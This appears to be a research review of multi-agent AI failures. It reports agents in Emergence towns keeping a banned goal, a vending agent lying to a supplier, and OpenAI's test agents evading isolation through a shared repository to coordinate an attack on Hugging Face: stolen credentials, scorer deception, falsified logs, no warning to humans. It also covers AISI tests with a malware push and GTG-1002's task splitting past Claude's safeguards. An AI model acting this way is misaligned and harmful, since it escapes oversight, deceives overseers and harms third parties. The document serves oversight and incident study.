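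Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. Mythos 5 groups gave the better option a majority in about 85% of them, and the other models' groups did so in 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option almost every time. If four agents voted by tossing coins, the better option would get at least three votes about 31% of the time, so most models' groups did about as badly as random voting, or worse, despite having all the evidence between them.

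A company that owns all four agents can avoid much of the problem by giving one agent all the facts, or by having each agent write down its private evidence before any of them states a preference. This is harder when the agents belong to different companies, or when the facts are confidential.

### Why more suspicion doesn't solve the problem

An owner who has read about the lying scout might tell an agent to ignore any report that no second source confirms. This rule works on the road, where scouts A and B confirm each other, nobody confirms D's report of 90 km/h, and the agent goes south. In the hiring meeting, agents following the same rule discard all four private facts, because each has only one source. That leaves three facts for Ana and one for Ben, so they hire Ana, the wrong person, even if every agent shares what it knows.

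The opposite rule, believing every report, works in the meeting example but fails in the road example. Applying the same level of suspicion everywhere trades one kind of mistake for the other, so Anthropic argues that trust has to depend on the source and the situation.

A better rule would distinguish reports that other sources contradict from reports that nobody else can confirm. Two scouts contradicted D, but nobody contradicted the facts about Ben. This rule fails, however, if one agent secretly works for Ben and invents a reference that only it has seen. To catch the lie, the group would have to phone the referee or know who gains if Ben is hired. Anthropic points out that people have built institutions for such cases, such as courts, which discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but still protect a lone witness. Agents have few such institutions to rely on.

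### Simulated towns

Other companies and researchers have put groups of agents together, though few of their experiments isolate one cause as clearly. Emergence AI, a New York startup that develops agents, ran eight simulated towns from 29 June 2026. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), each town began with the same ten characters and the same buildings. Agents needed credits to refill their energy, and the simulation permanently deleted any agent that stayed at zero for 24 hours. Agents could earn credits through community-approved work or steal them with a tool the researchers had supplied. Seven towns each ran on a single model, and the eighth mixed several.

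On the tenth day, every agent received a forged memo claiming that lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI systems, including the town. Inc. Russia reports that no town checked the claim before acting. The Gemini town passed a law to preserve its heritage within 78 minutes and later abolished its central bank. Several agents in the DeepSeek town did investigate and published a correction after two hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude town took two days to publish a correction. The failure to check was correlated, since every agent had received the same memo at the same time.

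The towns also faced a phishing campaign meant to lure agents into running harmful code. In all seven towns that were still running, agents recognised the threat and warned each other, but some used the material anyway, and a few saved it as helpful technical information. Anthropic similarly concluded that its Claude models know in the abstract that sources have their own interests and that agreement is not proof, but don't reliably act on this without a prompt. A test that only asks a model whether a message looks suspicious would miss this failure to act.

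The town whose agents ran on Grok had already ended, with all ten agents out of energy by the fourth day. A Bulgarian news report, *Нова притеснителна симулация*, says they ran out because they failed to cooperate.

Results from the company's first set of towns, reported in May, suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports 683 recorded crimes in 15 days among ten Gemini 3 Flash agents and none among the Claude agents. A Romanian article, *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual*, says that the GPT-5 Mini agents talked about cooperating but did too little, and that all were gone within seven days.

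These comparisons are weak because each model had only one town. When agents keep reacting to each other, a chance event on the first day can change what follows, so a second Gemini town might have been peaceful. Anthropic's 120 episodes per model are much stronger in this respect. Emergence also sells agent software and designed the towns to put agents under stress. In *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, Barkley (2026) writes only that the results "purport to show" what agents do in such situations.

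A town of agents can be peaceful and still be hard for people to control. The Claude agents in the second set of towns decided they needed to contact people outside the simulation, and four people answered them. Inc. Russia reports that the agents kept this shared goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that accept correction individually can resist it as a group. The Claude town may be an example, but confirming that would require testing whether a single Claude agent with the same goal would have obeyed the ban.

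### Real goods in Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained with each other on the company's Slack for a week without checking back with anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time but carried out the deals from only one, in which every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Those agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had.

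Copies of one model can evidently trade without fighting. But the market gave agents much less opportunity to harm one another than the server in the conflict experiment did. An agent that disliked an offer could refuse it, and nobody could change another agent's listing. The owners were also colleagues who met in person, so a seller could not take the money and disappear.

In two of the other versions, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. No goods changed hands in these versions, so the comparison is closer to a simulation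 based on people's real belongings and wishes than to a live test.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals 4.06 for fairness, compared with 4.05 among people with Opus, on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides. The evidence is less clear from the 28 people who had an Opus agent in one version and a Haiku agent in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, but it could also mean that a modest majority did notice, and 28 people are too few to tell.

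Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect on prices after accounting for the higher initial asking prices of such sellers. A 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that the way people instruct their agents does affect the results, which Anthropic acknowledges is somewhat in tension with its own finding. Anthropic says its results on stronger models resemble those of Zhu, Sun and colleagues, who studied in 2025 how a model's size affects its negotiating.

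The employees' agents also had little reason to deceive each other, though one invented a story about moving house while arranging an outing with a colleague's dog. Agents under more pressure have lied for gain. In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, agents are told they will be shut down if they do not maximise profit. Anthropic reports that Fable 5, in this simulation, falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted lower prices. The supplier had no second source, so it could not have caught the lie by comparing reports, as the agent with four scouts could.

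## The coordinated attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills and meant to keep them offline and isolated from each other. Nobody had planned the break-in, but the agents found a way to exchange messages and attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI would score their tests.

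Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. At OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and written reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI's technical report also covers the harm to Hugging Face and the months before the attack.

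### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must use that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent fails if it gets the flag any other way.

Some tasks are impossible because the vulnerability doesn't lead to the flag. The test's developers estimate that this unintended flaw affects 30–40% of the target programs. OpenAI found 198 tasks (22%) that no model had ever answered correctly. The lower figure may mean that the developers' estimate is too high, or that models found some of the flags by a forbidden route.

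OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. But the agents all installed software from the same internal repository, where they could leave traces that other agents could read. Agents in earlier training runs had used it to contact each other. On 12 May, one of these agents needed a file it didn't have and left a note asking any agent that found the file to upload it. The next day, other agents discovered such notes and began to write their own.

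OpenAI had several chances to notice. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using the repository as a message board during an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the repository. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. According to its report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the message board's significance.

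### From a request for help to an attack

Tens of thousands of agents ran in the new tests, some with budgets large enough to last for days. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 opened what became the main message board. It had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

Within the first hour, one agent proposed a way to work out the flag for any task, and another later confirmed that the method worked. The agents could have submitted those flags and passed. But the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to believe that a scorer would check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They therefore spent days trying to deceive this scorer, although OpenAI ran no such check.

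On the morning of 9 July, a new agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget found the board. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes, and the new agent began organising hundreds of agents to find a general way of fooling the scorer. PHASEONE10841 had also noticed that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset of AI runs on a similar test, and asked the board whether anyone had a login. The agents combined leaked credentials with previously unknown software flaws to get past the barriers, and some falsified parts of the records of their own actions to cover their tracks.

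An agent posted working Hugging Face logins on the morning of 10 July. Early on 11 July, the same agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal data, and hundreds of other agents stopped their own work to join in. By about 16:00, another agent was running its own commands on a Hugging Face server.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs. Many probably never submitted an answer, so nobody knows whether the scheme would have helped them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

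When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack (Willison, 2026). OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended (OpenAI, 2026).

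### What each number counts

The published figures refer to different groups of agents:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched in these tests |
| About 1,200 | Agents that took part in the main message board between 8 and 13 July |
| Over 70,000 | Separate messages and files on that board, of which about 6,000 were files |
| About 700 | Agents that took part in the attack, including preparation such as looking for leaked logins |
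| Over 90% of 533 | Share that joined the attack among agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began |
| About 60% | Share of messages and files on the afternoon of 11 July that concerned the attack |

The 90% figure covers only the 533 agents that had already found a forbidden channel and stayed on it, so it does not mean that nine in ten of OpenAI's agents would attack a company given the chance. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the lowest number that "tens of thousands" allows, only 6% took part on the board.

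Agents with impossible tasks were far more likely to end up on the board. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved. Relative to their numbers, those tasks came up about 47 times as often as the other 700. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part. An agent that solves its task quickly has little reason to explore its surroundings, and one with little time to reason may run out before it finds anything.

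### How the agents organised themselves

No one had put an agent in charge, but PHASEONE10841's successor became the main coordinator by reading what others were doing and handing out work. It gave about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, though its share fell from roughly 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July as other coordinators took over. The agents it assigned often delegated in turn, so its influence extended beyond the assignments it gave directly. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

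The agents also developed rules for things they shared. An agent could declare itself the owner of a file, call a "hold" to stop others from changing it, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because the team had agreed that only the owner would write to that location. The teammate looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown to give others time to veto, and then restored the file. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate.

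At other times coordination broke down. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, too little time for any of them to respond. Another found its work overwritten despite a hold and suspected a reckless or malicious agent, as the agents in Anthropic's server experiment suspected sabotage. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys for this, but one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

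False information also spread through the board. The agents' sandboxes sometimes reset without warning. One agent predicted the next wave of resets from the timing of two earlier waves and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but no wave came at the predicted time. In other cases, agents used the board to limit the damage from an error. After one agent tried to force a reset and never reported back, others warned everybody not to try it again.

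### The reasons the agents gave

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and tag every reason those 100 gave. The researchers did not have time to check the tags carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
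| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

By the same analysis, about 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' runs. OpenAI's report and an earlier article by Fortune (2026) instead describe the attack as an attempt to find or steal the answers. The two accounts overlap, because most agents mentioned both aims and a record of another agent's run could help with either. But an agent that already had a way to work out every flag had little use for an answer key, so the scorer is the more convincing motive.

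The agents did not mistake the attack for part of the test. Many wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether the attack was ethical. One refused to take part after concluding that another agent's activity on Hugging Face was malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete the company's machines. A third asked the board's permission to email the owner of a restricted dataset and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

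Such restraint was rare. One agent knew that the attack was out of scope but gave this reason for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the roughly 1,300 records found between three and six agents that considered warning a human, and none that tried. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. Others reported problems to the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

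### Why risk a task for the group?

We would expect most of this behaviour from agents trying to pass their own tasks. Sharing a discovery took an agent little effort, and a general trick for fooling the scorer would have helped all of them. One agent passing did not make another less likely to pass, so the agents had no reason to undercut each other as the sellers in the pricing experiments did.

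Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the experiments in which agents put their own tasks at risk. Some volunteered to disable the program they were supposed to attack because the result might be useful to the group, even though they would almost certainly fail their task if the experiment failed. Others ran tests whose results would reach the board only after their own run had ended, so they could not benefit. The main coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers with little budget left, and the recruiters sometimes applied heavy pressure.

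Many volunteers may have thought they had nothing to lose. Agents that had seen their flags before finding a legitimate route called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the imagined scorer to disqualify them. One poisoned agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run early, then decided that its prospects were already close to zero. But having nothing to lose only removes a reason to refuse, and doesn't give an agent that cares solely about its own task a reason to volunteer.

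Even a very weak concern for others could have been enough to make an agent volunteer, though. Suppose that a volunteer has a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 expected passes, and the others would gain 3. The volunteer would still run the experiment if it valued another agent's pass at only 1% of its own.

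Some agents put their own task first. The agent that invented one of the experiments prepared an ambitious version for its own run, then deleted it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk of failure greater than the possible benefit. Another promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. After a recruiter told it that the result would save hundreds, it wrote that it would keep its promise, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it did. Agents rarely traded favours directly, and the researchers noticed none that took from the board while avoiding its shared work.

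### Four explanations for the cooperation

A shared obstacle explains what the agents cooperated on. Hundreds of them had tasks they could not complete honestly, and they believed the same scorer was grading them. Their goals were also compatible, whereas in Anthropic's server experiment, copies of one model had contradictory orders and sabotaged each other. But a shared obstacle doesn't explain why agents would give up their own chance of passing, or why some helped with tasks unrelated to their own.

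Training may explain why the agents cooperated. OpenAI trains its models to divide a large job among subagents, which communicate through an official tool. A good subagent follows reasonable assignments and puts the whole job before its own part. OpenAI believes that its models carried this habit over to improvised channels, and that training then rewarded them for it. During one of the training runs that produced the main model, unauthorised communication remained about as common as before, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, increased sharply. The model had also been in training while agents were using the earlier message boards.

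This explanation of the agents' deference is plausible. The agent that tried to delay its experiment had first written, "We should obey collective." But OpenAI based the explanation on a review of its own training records, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the training. A stronger test would compare two copies of the model, trained alike except for the subagent exercises, on the same impossible tasks.

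About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Participation then rose to over 90% within hours, and agents that arrived later joined very quickly. Imitation would explain this speed, but the breakthrough also made the attack far more promising, so each agent might have joined even without knowing how many others had. Researchers could test the two explanations separately by telling some agents only about the breakthrough and others only about how many agents had joined.

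The agents often had the same idea because most of them ran on the same model. About 95% of the attackers used an unreleased OpenAI model that the company had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Two agents set up message boards in the same repository five hours apart, and PHASEONE10841, which set up the second, did not know about the first. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. No one wrote to the first mailbox, but agents used the second and others copied the idea, so a habit can begin with a shared model and spread by imitation.

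GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the same company as the main model, so its participation is weak evidence of how agents from different developers would behave together. But Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, and point to an incident during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The four explanations are compatible, but a shared obstacle and collaborative training seem the most important because together they account for both the agents' aim and their sacrifices.

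### Collusion, cascade and correlated failure

The attack involved all three kinds of failure. The agents' cooperation was collusion because it harmed Hugging Face and OpenAI, the principal of every agent, did not want it. The collusion was explicit, like the price floors in Anthropic's experiment, because the agents wrote down their plans.

The impossible tasks caused a correlated failure by giving hundreds of agents the same problem and the same reason to cheat. The false belief about the scorer is harder to classify, because many agents may have either drawn it independently from the same paper or picked it up from the board. For example, PHASEONE10841 told its successor that the scorer was strict. Proper isolation would have stopped the belief from spreading between agents, but not from arising in many of them separately.

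The break-in grew as a cascade. One agent's request led another to find logins, those logins made the first breakthrough possible, and the breakthrough drew in hundreds more agents. The incident also showed that agents can pass a failure on without running at the same time. On 19 July, after the earlier agents had stopped, agents running on a different internal model found material they had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems.

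But this is a poor example of safe agents forming an unsafe group, because the agents were not safe individually. On 8 May, an agent working alone on a spreadsheet task couldn't reach the files it needed and tried to break through the repository to get them. Testing single agents on impossible tasks could have revealed that tendency, but would have been less likely to reveal how readily they took orders from other agents.

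It is also unclear how much working as a group added to what the agents could do. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent probably could not have done alone, but they acknowledge that this is hard to judge. They credit different agents with the two main breakthroughs against Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI at one point attributes the main chain of break-ins to a single agent. Repeating the tests with properly isolated agents would help settle the question, but OpenAI has locked the main model away.

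### Would ordinary safeguards have helped?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasises that the models had reduced safeguards. The company had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full abilities. In preliminary experiments after the attack, it found the instructions and software of its public products made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

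OpenAI made these measurements itself, when it already knew what to look for. A hundredfold improvement in each agent also might not make a large group a hundred times safer. If each of 20,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one does is still about 86%, and agents that would never start a board might readily join one. However, few customers run thousands of agents on impossible hacking tasks with a shared repository.

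### The harm to Hugging Face

According to OpenAI, its agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They copied some private datasets, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases and internal messaging system. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code with a misleading description, but the change never took effect. The agents also misused accounts or systems belonging to customers of two other companies.

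The known harm was mostly the exposure of private data and credentials rather than destruction. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents could have done much worse with the access they had. The attack involved an unusually large number of agents, but it is at most a borderline case of a large-scale incident because the direct damage fell on one company and some of its users.

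### How independent was the investigation?

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the investigators used roughly $400,000 of free access to its models. They worked on site for six days, over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, could remove any non-public information from their report and allowed them to quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

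They reply that they stand by their substantive claims, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where indicated in the report. The published version includes findings that embarrass OpenAI, such as the falsified records and the absence of any attempt to warn a human. It also contradicts the company's explanation of the agents' motives. OpenAI therefore did not suppress everything unfavourable, but readers cannot check what it removed.

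The outside investigation's narrow scope is a bigger problem than the redactions, because the investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned remedies. The public has to rely largely on OpenAI for that information. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) criticises OpenAI's monitoring and governance, and says the company's report leaves open what controls the industry should adopt.

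The records the investigators had on their second visit covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. On their third visit, OpenAI gave them a much fuller set, and they learned that agents had falsified parts of some records. To check the new set, they traced 100 randomly chosen messages and found the likely author of 99. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

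The researchers could read only a fraction of the material themselves, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, even though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. For example, its summary of the misleading code change did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. They noticed no lies from Sol but are not confident that they would have caught one. The original messages and the traces on Hugging Face's servers leave little doubt about the basic events. The agents' motives, and the percentages that depend on Sol's reading of them, are less certain.

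## What the incident record shows and what it misses

Public databases hold several thousand reports of AI incidents, but only a few clearly depended on AI agents interacting with each other. The best documented are the attack on Hugging Face, an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board, and a series of British security tests. All three arose while a single organisation was training or testing the agents, not while different companies' agents were doing ordinary business with each other.

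The list may be short because such failures are rare, because few agents interact yet, or because the people who record incidents don't ask about interaction.

### What the databases count

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) gives an idea of how many agent incidents are on record. The researchers searched two hand-curated databases, AIAAIC (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505 records), which partly overlap. They looked for known agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They found 979 candidates and kept 695, all of them failures that arose between an agent and people. They also removed entries such as speculative systems and marketing claims, so the 284 they dropped can't be used as a count of failures between agents.

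The main records differ in what they count and in how they treat interaction:

| Record | What it counts | Whether it records interaction between agents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harmful or nearly harmful events, each linked to public reports | Only in the written description |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation | No dedicated field |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards that software finds in the news | No dedicated field |
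| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Entries from the AI Incident Database, sorted by a language model | "Multi-agent risks" is one of 24 categories, and each incident gets only one |
| Agent Incident Registry | Publicly disclosed failures and weaknesses of agents | "Multi-agent system" is one of 12 labels for the part of a system involved |
| METR's catalogue | Cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions | No, it scores only overreach and deception |

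The page *AI agent systems* collects the AI Incident Database's entries on agents. Many concern one agent and its owner, such as the Replit coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025. Other entries have "agents" in the title but describe criminals who used agents as tools, for instance to steal medical records in Argentina. Counting titles that mention several agents would therefore badly overstate the number of multi-agent failures, so a reader has to go through the descriptions.

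The MIT tracker has a category for multi-agent risks, but its counts are hard to use because it assigns each incident to only one category. The Hugging Face attack would fit under cyberattacks, misalignment or multi-agent risks, and if the classifying model picked either of the first two, the attack would be missing from the multi-agent count. In an older version of the *AI Incident Tracker*, the overwhelming majority of system-safety incidents fell under "lack of capability or robustness". A cascade that began with one agent's mistake could easily end up there too. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares several models' classifications with those of human experts, but on only ten incidents. The tracker's developers are considering scoring each incident on every category, which would help.

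Automated records can also get basic facts wrong. The OECD monitor has at least three entries on the wiki episode, which took place in 2026. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023. The third, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), merges it with the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone counting these entries would record one episode as three incidents in three different years.

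*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of agent failures. It contains 487 records, down from 602 candidates after duplicates were merged. Only 184 involved real harm. Most of the rest are weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated before anyone was hurt. The label for multi-agent systems marks where a failure occurred, not necessarily what caused it, so it can apply even when one agent in a team of five deletes a database without any involvement from the other four.

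### METR's 44 incidents

METR collected 44 incidents for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 came from its own tests of models, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that wanted to remain anonymous. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on three of its models. Nearly half of the incidents therefore come from one company's publications, probably more because Anthropic publishes a lot than because its agents behave badly.

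METR found more than 100 solutions in its tests that it considered cheating, but included only the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never noticed.

The catalogue covers only agents that clearly acted against their users' intentions, so it excludes some of the most important failures between agents. For example, it would omit a case where two shops' pricing agents did exactly what their owners wanted and customers paid more as a result. The figure of 44 is therefore not a count of multi-agent incidents, and the true number could be higher.

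METR also reported that agents did not effectively disable monitors or erase evidence from their logs in any of the 44 cases. Within two months of the report, agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified parts of their records. After OpenAI disclosed that attack, METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask, among other things, whether different copies of a model colluded.

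The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), backed by more than 30 countries, assesses research on general-purpose AI rather than cataloguing incidents. According to Reid and colleagues' summary, it finds that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent fails and that interactions between agents add further risks. The report came out in February 2026, so these findings cannot rest on the wiki episode, the British tests or the Hugging Face attack.

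### A message board on a German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki about programming that had received about twenty edits in ten years. From May 2026, OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 edits. The agents were working on timed research tasks and were supposed to be able to read the web but not write to it. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) explains that they found an old feature of the wiki that let them post anyway. They shared answers and ways around their restrictions. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find.

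The agents used more than 3,700 names, but one agent can post under several, so nobody knows how many took part. The direct harm was small. The agents took over an almost abandoned website and left its moderators with a lot to clean up. But the incident depended on interaction between agents, because an agent can copy another's answer only after it has been posted.

The wiki and the Hugging Face attack both involved OpenAI agents, and Simon points out that they share a development context. If OpenAI's training made its agents unusually ready to cooperate, that could explain both episodes, so they don't count as two independent confirmations of the same danger.

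One set of agents could count as one incident or more than ten, depending on the counting rules. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the wiki, Incident 1668, and another for agents that misused a link-shortening service at Vanderbilt University. Fortune (2026) reported on a dozen more websites that the agents had reached. Under Kumar and colleagues' rules, a campaign counts as a single record however many sites it touches.

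### Shared accounts in British security tests

On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a real supply-chain attack, an attempt to slip harmful code into software that other people will install, during cybersecurity tests. The model pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. Anderson reports that Mythos 5 agents also used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

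A single agent could have pressured the maintainer, so the attack alone is weak evidence of a group failure. The shared repositories and accounts are better evidence, because AISI's runs were meant to be independent. Those repositories and accounts also gave agents a way to benefit from work done in another run. OpenAI's agents benefited in a similar way from material left in the company's software repository.

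Anderson considers this episode less serious than the Hugging Face attack. It matters mainly because the agents ran on another company's model, so unwanted coordination is not unique to OpenAI's training. Anderson suspects that Anthropic also trains its models to work as subagents, which could explain the similarity, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

The AI Incident Database lists these tests under a title about "unsanctioned actions on the live internet", so a search of its titles for collusion or coordination would miss them.

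### GTG-1002 and the people who gave the orders

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for cyber espionage. The group, which reportedly had links to the Chinese state, got past Claude's safeguards and automated 80–90% of its attacks on about 30 targets. According to Anderson, the group had Claude break the campaign into subtasks that looked harmless, then gave them to other Claude agents.

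Anderson lists GTG-1002, the Hugging Face attack and the British tests as three prominent multi-agent incidents. In GTG-1002, several agents worked together, and their work harmed others. But people chose the goal and wanted the agents to cooperate, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents apart. GTG-1002 is therefore a case of misuse rather than collusion that the agents began themselves.

Cutting the connections between the sub-agents would have done little to prevent the attack, because the hackers could have copied the results from one conversation into the next by hand. To stop them, Anthropic had to recognise that many innocent-looking requests were part of one attack. Anderson says its monitoring failed at this, though the company eventually detected and blocked the campaign. He also cites Makins and colleagues, who found that monitors fail against attacks split up this way if they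 examine each agent's actions separately.

Like the payroll leak in the first section, the case shows how tasks that look harmless individually can combine to cause harm. One sub-agent might list the software on a server and another might write a program to test a password. A company's own security staff could do either task as part of their routine work.

### Claims that lose their source

Writers often illustrate the dangers of connected agents with stories and statistics that don't support the point. Kumar and colleagues filter out many of these by admitting a case to their collection only if they can open a source and quote a passage that establishes the event. When they closed the collection, 52 leads had failed this test and remained in quarantine.

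One example is the claim that 41–87% of multi-agent systems "fail in production". Those figures come from Cemri and colleagues' benchmark runs.

Another popular example is a story about rebookings at Air Canada, which may have happened but should be set aside until someone produces a source. The airline's well-documented AI case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a chatbot gave one customer wrong information about bereavement fares. No other agent passed on the mistake, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible in 2024.

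Genuine sources can also mislead through their wording. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking anything. A paper about this calls it a "real-world" exploit in its title, but nobody has documented harm to a customer, so Kumar and colleagues count it as a demonstration.

Among records in Kumar and colleagues' registry in which a generative AI system acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants. This difference does not by itself show that autonomy is dangerous, because researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve any harm, make up 76 of the 83 records about assistants and only 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the percentages as failure rates. They also acknowledge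 that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how serious the problem looks.

### How rarely companies connect their agents

Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connect their agents on purpose outside coding tools, which is the simplest explanation for the short list. Companies that put agents in front of customers tightly restricted them. One agent might direct a query to a specialist agent, but it usually handed over the whole conversation and took no further part. Agents have little opportunity to misunderstand each other when only one is active at a time and the handover leaves nothing out.

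Reid and colleagues based this finding on consultations rather than a survey, and they call it a snapshot of a fast-moving market. They thank ten people for describing industry practice, and those people's employers may be more careful than most.

They expect connections to spread, and they sort them into three tiers according to the rules that any two interacting agents have in common:

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example | Basis for trust |
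|---|---|---|---|
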